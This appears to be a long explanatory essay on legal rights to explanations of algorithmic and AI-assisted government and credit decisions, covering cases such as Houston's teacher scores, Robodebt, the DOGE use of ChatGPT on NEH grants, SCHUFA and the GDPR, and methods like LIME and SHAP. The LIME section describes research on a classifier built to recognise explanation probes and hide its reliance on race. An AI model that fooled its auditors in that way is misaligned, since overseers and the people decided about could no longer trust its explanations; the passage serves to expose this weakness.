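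The algorithm caused only part of the harm. In the case that first drew the national ombudsman's attention, officials had stopped the allowances of 232 families because they suspected the families' childcare agency, not because of a risk score. The repayment rule would have ruined families even if their flags had come with a perfect explanation. The lack of an explanation did most harm at the human review, which was supposed to catch the algorithm's mistakes. An official who learned that a second passport had raised a family's score might have dismissed the flag or complained about the algorithm.

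### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program from the software company SAS. The program compared pupils' test results with predictions based on their earlier results, and attributed the difference to the teacher. The district wanted to remove teachers whose scores stayed low. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014.

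The teachers wanted to know how the program had produced their scores and whether anyone could check them. The district could not answer, because SAS kept the method secret even from the district, and the district did not audit the results. SAS gave the teachers' expert restricted access to some material, but not enough to recalculate a score. The district also did not fix mistakes quickly, because the program scored teachers relative to one another and correcting one score could change everyone else's.

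In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, ruled that the teachers could take their case to trial. Their contracts gave them a property right in their jobs, which the government could take away only through a fair procedure. A teacher could lose her job because of a typing error or a bug, and she had no meaningful way to find the mistake. Smith rejected the argument that using the scores was irrational, since a government may rely on a rough measure. He also let SAS keep its method secret, because in his view the proper remedy for a policy that depends on an uncheckable secret is to end the policy. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

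These teachers needed the data behind their own scores, not just a clear description of EVAAS. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) draws on 168 legal cases to argue that people cannot effectively contest a decision without access to the evidence. Someone told only that her risk score was 0.73 cannot verify the number, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. Stewart describes five ways a challenge can fail and finds that most reforms address only opacity.

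Australia's Robodebt scheme caused serious harm even though its method was easy to understand. From 2016 the government took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, and to have lied when he reported no income. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so the average could not prove a debt. The government conceded this in a 2019 court case and in 2020 promised to refund about A$721 million. The scheme was at fault because it was unlawful, not because it lacked an explanation, and government lawyers had doubted the method before it began.

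### Reasons from ChatGPT

A language model can write an official's reasons for her, which none of those three systems could do. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how American officials used ChatGPT in this way on a large scale. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholarship.

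NEH staff had first rated existing grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects the new administration disfavoured. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet. He asked whether it related "at all" to DEI, and told ChatGPT to answer yes or no with an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither official read the grant applications. ChatGPT flagged a history of how the plastics industry had influenced building codes, and its explanation described the industry's lobbying and ended with "#DEI".

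In court, the government tried to separate the cancellations from these answers. The judge replied that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes" (quoted in Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). Similarly, the registrar in *Vavilov* was responsible for the analyst's report.

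The grantees had also argued that it was arbitrary to cancel so many grants without considering each one. But McMahon's central holdings concern free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority, so the ruling is a better guide to who is responsible for an AI system's reasons than to how good those reasons must be. The grantees were fortunate that the prompts and answers survived in a spreadsheet. Ascher notes that such open evidence of discrimination is extremely rare. A more careful official could have asked for a neutral-sounding reason to cancel a grant and then deleted the conversation.

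AI can also affect the record before anyone decides. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether public comments support or oppose a proposed rule. The AI might label a comment from an engineer who has found a flaw in the agency's calculations "opposed", along with thousands of form letters. The agency could then overlook an important aspect of the problem, which *State Farm* prohibits, even though no official chose to ignore it.

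### Capability and accountability

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the law professor Nicholas Caputo argues that such problems belong to a much older pattern, which he calls the capability-accountability trap. Governments need expertise to deal with complicated technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less courts, legislators and the public can understand what it does.

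His first example is railway regulation. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 because judges and legislators could not keep up with railway companies and their rates. The judges could not evaluate the commission's economics either, so by 1913 the Supreme Court was asking whether the commission had followed a fair procedure and had enough evidence. The same thing happened during the New Deal and again with computer models of pollution. In one such case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

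Procedure made individual decisions easier to review, but over time it made government slow and hard to understand. The US Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule, although the law requires only a "concise" statement.

Caputo reads recent Supreme Court decisions as attempts to make government easier to follow. In 2024 the court stopped deferring to agencies on what statutes mean, and in June 2026 it let the president dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress had made independent. He thinks these decisions give up expertise to gain clarity. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo hopes AI will make it easier to check government, for example by letting a legislator's staff ask questions about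 a huge record in plain English.

Air pollution limits involve a real trade-off between accountability and capability, because a cruder method would probably produce a worse limit. The Dutch and Houston systems are weaker examples. Both governments gave up accountability without having shown that they gained much capability in return, and an agency does not know whether its system is any good if it cannot check it.

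### Caputo's three proposals and one benefits claim

If the rules that Caputo proposes applied to the man with the spinal injury, the benefits office would have to compile a Model and System Dossier before using its model. The dossier would become part of the official record. It would describe the model's purpose, training data, error rates for different groups, known failures, updates and supplier contract, and list the officials responsible. It would also record whether human reviewers use their power to disagree.

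The man's lawyer would find this last entry especially useful. If officers overrule the model in 4 of every 1,000 cases and spend ninety seconds on each file, she can argue that nobody really considered his claim. The dossier might also show that the model often wrongly refuses people with gaps in their medical records. But it describes the system as a whole, so she would still have to show that the gap in his records affected the decision in his case. Caputo would have the office document whatever explanations the model can produce and their known limitations, but would not require a full account of each decision.

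Caputo's second proposal covers model updates. An agency must normally announce a proposed rule change and invite comments, but a supplier can change how a model treats claimants without changing the text of any rule. Caputo would require the agency to give notice and explain the expected effects whenever an update materially changes outcomes, the factors behind them, the groups affected or the model's basic design. If the update effectively rewrites a rule, the agency would have to follow the ordinary procedure for amending rules.

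The overall refusal rate could hide such a change. Suppose the office refuses 400 of every 1,000 claims both before and after an update. Among the 100 claimants with gaps in their records, refusals rise from 50 to 68, while among the other 900 they fall from 350 to 332. The proposal covers changes for particular groups, but someone must first identify people with gaps in their records as a group to count. A supplier could also make five small updates that each fall below the threshold but together exceed it, so the office should compare every new version with the last one it announced, not just the previous one.

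Under the third proposal, deference to audit, a court would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept the dossier, tested and monitored the model, and obtained independent verification. The man could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Caputo prefers this to making agencies translate a model's output into conventional reasons, because that encourages plausible explanations that may have nothing to do with how the model works. Whether a good audit can make a decision legitimate is also disputed, but the presumption would at least give agencies a reason to look for errors.

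The presumption could harm this claimant if the office has always misread "most days". A model that auditors test against the office's past decisions could pass with 97% accuracy by repeating the mistake. Caputo limits deference to technical matters, so a judge should decide the meaning of "most days" herself. But a single score mixes facts with law, and she may not realise that it depends on a legal question. An office could reduce this risk by having lawyers decide a sample of the test cases afresh.

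The plan also depends on who does the audits. Caputo suggests units inside agencies, backed by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025, so an auditor whom the president cannot remove may be worth the extra cost. Caputo accepts that the plan will fail if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then only add paperwork.

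Even if the man won his case, he might wait months for the money. Cancelling every decision that a flawed model had influenced could leave the office with an unmanageable backlog and stop payments to people it had treated correctly. Caputo therefore thinks courts may do better to send the problem back to the agency and let the decisions stand in the meantime, unless the model systematically refused eligible people.

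### Whether an agency must defend its own reasoning

Cofone starts from the individual decision and argues that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend their reasoning, although AI sometimes makes this harder. On this view, an agency with perfect documentation would still have to explain in its letter to an applicant why he does not qualify. The Dutch reviewers could not have met this standard because they did not know why they had been given a claim to review.

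The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. The dossier can show that a model is a sensible source of leads, and an officer can then establish the facts in the ordinary way, by arranging a medical examination or visiting the man at home to see whether he can dress. Sarid and Ben-Zvi make a similar exception. They object to predictions that nobody can verify on receiving them, but not to a facial recognition match that a person can confirm by comparing two photographs. Even for unverifiable predictions, they regard the lack of reasons as a drawback that greater efficiency can sometimes outweigh.

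The positions conflict when a prediction is all the agency has. If an office uses a model to guess who will still need help in three years, no home visit can settle the matter today. Caputo could accept such a prediction from a well-audited model, whereas Cofone's principle would require the office to defend the reasoning behind it. For a decision that removes someone's income, the second view seems right to me

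 because the person who loses it has nothing else to argue with.

Agencies also sometimes have more to disclose than they admit. Cofone argues this in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, using an example from American health insurance. UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients needed care after leaving hospital, and managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of its predictions. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean fewer than 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, but if even a fifth of the other refusals were wrong, nearly 20,000 mistakes would have gone uncorrected.

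The company could have reported those two rates without revealing any code. Cofone suggests that organisations publish outcomes and error rates, and show more sensitive material to auditors or regulators in confidence. He also doubts the common objection that people will game a system once they understand it. People can game a system only if they can easily change what it measures without really improving their position, and a spinal injury is hard to fake on a scan.

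*Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an analysis in Leiden University's repository, examines whether the duty to give reasons can work when EU bodies rely on AI. It concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps. Article 41, for instance, does not mention whether an EU body must disclose that it used a model.

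In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) think the existing duty to explain decisions is enough. To check that AI-supported decisions meet it, they propose an "administrative Turing test", under which an agency may use a system's decisions only if a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from a human's. In one of their examples, a Danish parent seeks compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. The agency must explain why the illness does or does not count as serious under the statute, whether a person or an AI system prepared the decision.

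The test made more sense in 2019, when little software could write convincing letters. A language model can now write a letter that passes the test but is based on a misreading of the child's diagnosis.

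## The individual's right to an explanation

Judges and agencies owe reasons because of the power they hold, whether or not anyone asks. Data protection law instead gives the people affected by a decision their own right to an explanation, even from companies with no general duty to justify themselves to the public, such as banks and credit bureaus, which sell assessments of how reliably people pay.

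The man with the spinal injury could benefit from such a right. The officer's letter cites his doctor's report but doesn't mention the model. With an explanation, he might learn that the model scored his claim at 0.83 and that the eight-month gap in his medical records counted against him. He could then explain the gap. But most versions of the right depend on how heavily the officer relied on the model, which is one of the things the man would be asking about.

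### Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. The EU generalised the idea in 1995 and kept it in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on people or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least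 let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Such decisions may use health data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest, so a benefits office that fed medical records into a fully automated system would probably need a statute authorising it.

A decision still falls under Article 22 if an officer signs whatever the model recommends, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome and must look at the relevant information.

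Article 15(1)(h) lets anyone ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions of this kind about them and, if it does, demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to volunteer much the same information. Lawyers long disagreed about whether these articles gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision, because only the non-binding preamble mentions one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that people could claim only a general description of the system. The EU Court of Justice decided otherwise in 2025, but it first had to settle who makes the decision when one organisation advises another.

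### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations and sells the resulting score to banks. After a bank refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which data it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had decided to refuse the loan.

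In December 2023 the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was also worried that a gap in protection would leave the applicant without an explanation, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, denied making a decision.

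Under the ruling, the supplier of an AI adviser can be the legal decision-maker if the customer's staff nearly always follow its recommendations, even if the contract leaves the customer free to ignore them. The supplier then needs a ground under Article 22 for automating the decision and must answer requests for an explanation.

The court did not say how to measure "strongly". If a benefits office bought scores from an outside company and its officers departed from them in 4 of every 1,000 cases, the officers would clearly be relying strongly on the scores. It would be much harder to tell if they departed from them in 150. Even when an officer treats the score as one of five considerations, it can still decide a close case.

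### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer could not afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered the bureau to provide meaningful information about the logic of the check. The bureau pleaded trade secrecy, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the customer was entitled to know.

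The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation. The bureau must set out the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The court derived this from the right to contest an automated decision, because people cannot usefully challenge a decision they do not understand. Whether an explanation is adequate therefore depends largely on whether the person can use it to challenge the decision.

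Handing over the formula fails that test because the GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible, and an algorithm or a description of every step in the calculation is neither. If the bureau had sent the customer an equation with 200 coefficients, it would have disclosed everything, but the customer would still not have noticed that they had lost the contract because of a recent change of address. The court suggested that a bureau might instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. For example, a customer could check the statement "If you had lived at this address for three years instead of eight months, the check would have approved you" against their tenancy agreement.

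An explanation of that kind describes one change at a time, and the company picks the change, so the company could mention the address and leave out a more troubling factor. The explanation's reliability also depends on the method that produced it, and these methods have serious technical limits when applied to large models.

The court held that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret, but the court ruled that a country may not settle that balance in advance. The procedure guarantees that someone independent reviews the material, but the customer is still at a disadvantage because they have to argue for disclosure of something that only the company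 and the reviewer have read.

According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. A German regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), had already held that a credit agency must explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight. The court added that people may claim compensation for the feeling of powerlessness that an opaque system can cause.

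### The German ruling of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied both European rulings to SCHUFA on 21 October 2026, in four nearly identical cases. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. In October 2023 SCHUFA had sent a man a letter with a table of every score it had passed on about him over the previous twelve months, with a rating from "++" to "–" for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. The letter did not explain why the probabilities that he would pay, all given in reply to enquiries from the same bank, ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%.

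The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him how it weighed the criteria that influenced his score most, and how informative the score was. The Federal Court set that order aside and sent all four cases back, so SCHUFA formally won, but the court's reasons were less favourable to it.

SCHUFA succeeded on the question of when the right arises. The Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man. The Federal Court disagreed and held that he can demand an explanation of the calculation only if a third party relied decisively on the score in dealing with him. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it shows only to the person concerned. If that is true, he has no right to an explanation of that score.

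A refused customer can hardly prove what went on inside a bank. The court accepted that this could make the right worthless, so it created a presumption. If the claimant shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected with it, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time, a court will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, notes that the judges named six appeal courts that had asked too much of claimants. One was the Nuremberg court, which held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (OLG Nürnberg, 2025) that a mere possibility that the score had influenced someone was insufficient. A mere possibility is still insufficient, but claimants can now prove actual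 influence much more easily.

SCHUFA's side argued that banking law requires banks to assess customers' creditworthiness for themselves. The court replied that this duty did not show how much weight the score carries in practice. The same reasoning would apply to most institutions that use AI advisers. A benefits officer, for example, also has a legal duty to exercise independent judgment, but that duty is poor evidence that she did so. However, a court would have to extend the presumption to cover her, because the German cases concerned contracts.

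If the score was decisive, the 2023 letters did not explain enough. SCHUFA must say how it arrived at each rating and how it weighs the types of data against one another, and it must explain obvious puzzles such as the swing from 2% to 22%. It does not have to disclose the formula, but it cannot refuse to explain by saying in general terms that its method is secret. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) points out that the Dresden court must decide how much detail this requires.

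In the Federal Court's view, the GDPR does not entitle claimants to information about how scientifically sound a score is, which they might want more than the weights. A man could therefore learn that four changes of address had lowered his score, but not whether people who move often are worse at paying their bills. A new scoring provision in Germany's data protection statute, in force since 20 November 2026, addresses this gap.

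Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption, which she compares to inferring lightning from thunder, but objects that people may look inside the system only once the bank has refused the loan or the landlord has let the flat to someone else. She argues that this turns a right meant to give citizens control over their data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. Her objection is strongest for irreversible losses, like the flat. It is weaker for mistakes in the data, because Article 15 separately entitles everyone to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, and they can correct a wrong entry before it harms them.

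Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took the same view of the condition in a case it decided on 11 June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating in April 2019, and he first asked for his data in April 2021. Austria's data protection authority ordered the credit bureau to explain, and a lower court upheld the order, finding that a bad rating could lead the company to refuse payment by instalments automatically. The bureau's lawyers objected that it was apparently enough for a score to have contributed to a decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The higher court agreed with them and overturned the judgment because nobody had established that the company had made any particular decision about the man.

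### The Uber fine

Regulators can also enforce these rights without waiting for each person to sue. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), sets out the findings. Software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found that these were fully automated decisions, which Article 22 prohibited, and that Uber had not given drivers the information about them that Article 13 requires.

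Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that an Uber spokesperson told Reuters the company's policies include human reviews. The dispute may therefore depend on what those reviews involved at the time. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority said that a reviewer must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it.

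The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, below the GDPR maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A human rights organisation filed the original complaint in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL. Few of those drivers could have pursued a multinational company alone for six years. Many people would not know that they could complain. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

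In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal would make clear that a company can automate a decision even when a human could have made it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right designed for decisions that humans make with an AI system's help. A person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation must have decided "on the basis of the output" of the system, but not necessarily solely on that basis.

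The right covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, score creditworthiness, select job applicants, mark students, assess asylum claims or help judges research and interpret facts and law. Article 86 excludes the listed systems that help run critical infrastructure. The benefits claimant would qualify, but the same man as a surgical patient probably would not, because the Act mostly treats medical software as high-risk through its separate rules for regulated products, which Article 86 does not cover.

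How much he would learn is uncertain. The office could reply that the model had produced an advisory score, that an officer had considered it alongside his file, and that the main element of the decision was the doctor's report. That answer would describe the model's role without explaining why the score was high. A court might demand more, by analogy with *Dun & Bradstreet*, but the office can pass on only what it knows, which may be little if it bought the model. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR still governs fully automated decisions.

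An amending law has postponed the Act's duties for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These duties include keeping logs, arranging human oversight, giving users enough information to interpret the output, and telling people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. Because it is in a different chapter from those duties, on a literal reading it could have applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes a listed system high-risk is among the postponed provisions, so a claimant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Until the duty to notify people applies, a claimant might not even know that such a system was involved. Public authorities may also have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

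### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but later loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on any lawful basis, with some restrictions, and not only under the three old exceptions.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so it would still apply to a British version of the spinal injury claim. Under Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest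 the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government could change the definition without a new Act of Parliament.

People in the UK can still ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. British courts don't have to follow *SCHUFA* or *Dun & Bradstreet*, which the Court of Justice decided after the UK left the EU, but they may take them into account. If an officer did conduct a real review, these articles don't cover the claimant, who would have to rely on general administrative law, including the *Tameside* duty on officials to inform themselves.

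### Refused credit in the United States

Americans have no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but since the 1970s they have had a strong one in a single field, credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives the lender 30 days to respond after receiving a complete application. The lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

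Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal factor because that factor seems odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted against him, the lender must say so in the notice, even if he can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If a person made the decision by judgment, the reasons must come from the parts of the record that person actually reviewed. So the lender must give notice whether the refusal came from a model, a loan officer or both.

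The lender's explanation is also brief. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how a factor worked against the applicant or how much it mattered, so "length of residence" is acceptable as a reason. The German court would expect a considerably fuller explanation from SCHUFA.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule against many lenders, advised in 2022 that a lender cannot refuse to give reasons because its algorithm is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that lenders may not choose the closest reason on a standard checklist if it is not the real one. The bureau can easily reverse such guidance, and under new leadership it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the bureau's guidance, because Congress wrote that duty into the statute.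 In November 2025 the bureau proposed changes to Regulation B, mainly to remove liability for practices with unintended discriminatory effects, but left the notice requirement unchanged.

### Decisions that a human signs

How far these rights help the benefits claimant depends mostly on what the officer did before she signed the decision letter. If she accepted the recommendation without considering his case, both EU and UK law treat the decision as automated. If an outside company supplied the score and she drew strongly on it, the company's calculation is itself a decision under *SCHUFA*, even though she signed the letter.

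The claimant may be worse off if the office runs the same software itself. The Court of Justice was closing a gap between two organisations, and when only one office is involved, a court would naturally ask only whether the human review was real. To protect the claimant there, a court would have to extend the ruling, which it could do because his position is the same in both situations.

In the actual case, the officer's review was more than a token one because she looked through the man's papers, but the recommendation probably still determined the result. The GDPR probably gives him no right to an explanation of that recommendation. AI advisers are ordinarily used this way, and the law creates an awkward incentive, because an office can avoid the right to an explanation by adding a modest amount of human review that seldom changes a result. Article 86 should narrow this gap for the listed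 uses. The American credit rule never had the gap, because it applies to a refusal regardless of who made it.

| Rule | What triggers the right | What the person must be able to learn | Does it reach a decision that a human signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to his data, in intelligible form | Only if the review was a token one, or if the signer drew strongly on a score |
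| AI Act, Article 86 (in practice probably from December 2027) | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with significant effects that he considers harmful | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, with a chance to respond, involve a human and contest it | Only if the human involvement was not meaningful |
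| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A refusal of credit or similar adverse action | The specific principal reasons, without weights or a description of the method | Yes, but only for credit |

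## Whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones

Suppose the man with the spinal injury wins a right to an explanation, and the benefits office has to tell him why its model scored his claim at 0.83. Nobody there knows, because the model produced only a number. The office needs to get reasons out of the model, and the man's right is worth little unless those reasons match the process that produced the score. Researchers call this match faithfulness.

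### Models that people can read

A model simple enough to read needs no separate explanation. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes AnFiSA, software that helps geneticists find the few variants in a person's DNA that might cause disease. It checks each variant against an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that applies determines whether the variant is selected or rejected. For example, one rule rejects any variant with a frequency of at least 1% in a large population database. The full list has 21 steps and selects 55 variants out of about 5.6 million. For one variant in a gene called OBSCN, the record shows every rule that did not apply and then the one that did. That rule selects variants when a person has a different one in each copy of the gene.

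This explanation is completely faithful, and a geneticist who disagrees with the result can point to the rule she would change. But the record doesn't include the reason the threshold is 1% rather than 0.5%. Some of the facts also come from other programs, whose workings she may be unable to follow. AnFiSA checks in advance that each rule uses an appropriate kind of evidence, so that a fact about a whole gene isn't treated as a fact about one variant. A benefits office could write a similar list of rules, but someone would first have to turn a file of letters and scans into yes-or-no facts. If the office used a language model for that job, people could read the rules but couldn't follow how the model had produced the facts.

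### LIME

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, builds a simple imitation of a complicated model around a single case. It needs the man's record and permission to query the model. It makes many altered copies of the record, with a shorter gap in the medical history or a different age, and collects the model's score for each. It then fits a formula that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

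g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

LIME chooses the weights that bring the formula's scores closest to the model's, and these weights are the explanation. Copies more like the original count more in this fit. A weight of 0.04 on months without medical records would mean that, for people much like this man, each extra month raises the score by about 0.04.

The formula works only for people much like him. Babic and colleagues compare it to a straight line that touches a curve at one point but cannot follow the rest, so the weights that explain one applicant's refusal will not explain another's. The weights also depend on how widely the altered copies vary. Suppose gaps of up to six months do not affect the model's score and all longer gaps raise it by the same amount. If LIME tests gaps of seven to nine months, the length of the gap will appear to make no difference. If it tests gaps of zero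 to sixteen months, longer gaps will appear to raise the score. Two careful analysts could therefore give the man contradictory accounts of the same decision.

A dishonest supplier can also exploit the altered copies, which often don't resemble any real person's record. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used data about COMPAS defendants to build a deliberately racist classifier that could recognise LIME's altered copies. It classified real defendants by race and the altered copies by an irrelevant feature, so LIME's explanations gave the irrelevant feature as the basis for its decisions.

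### SHAP and a worked example

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a model's score among the features that contributed to it. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing the gains or costs of a joint project. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice books, the fare is $10 because of her good passenger rating, and adding Bob raises it to $20. If Bob books, the fare is $15, and adding Alice raises it to $20. Alice adds $10 in one order and $5 in the other, so her share is the average, $7.50. Bob adds $10 or $15, so his share is $12.50.

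For a model with n features, the credit for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The number of features in S is s, and v(S) is the model's estimate from those features alone. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to that estimate. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which those in S come before i and the rest come after it.

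Suppose a model estimates the risk that a claim is invalid from two features: a gap in the medical records (A) and an application by telephone (B). The estimate is 0.30 with neither known, 0.50 with only A, 0.40 with only B and 0.80 with both. The features can be added in two orders, and each order gets half the weight.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
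| B first, then A | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP credit) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The credits add up to 0.50, exactly the difference between the starting estimate of 0.30 and the final one of 0.80. Much of SHAP's appeal is that it accounts for the whole score in this way.

However, the credits are a poor guide to what would change the result. Suppose the office refuses claims that score above 0.45, and the man persuades it to disregard the gap. Subtracting the gap's credit of 0.30 would put his score at 0.50, which is still too high. His score would actually fall to 0.40, the estimate with B alone, and he would get his allowance. The two figures differ because A and B together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits the extra 0.20 equally between them.

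The analyst also has to decide what "not known" means, because most models need a value for every feature. Analysts usually fill in values from other people's records and average the resulting scores. Comparing the man with all past claimants could give different credits from comparing him with other people with spinal injuries.

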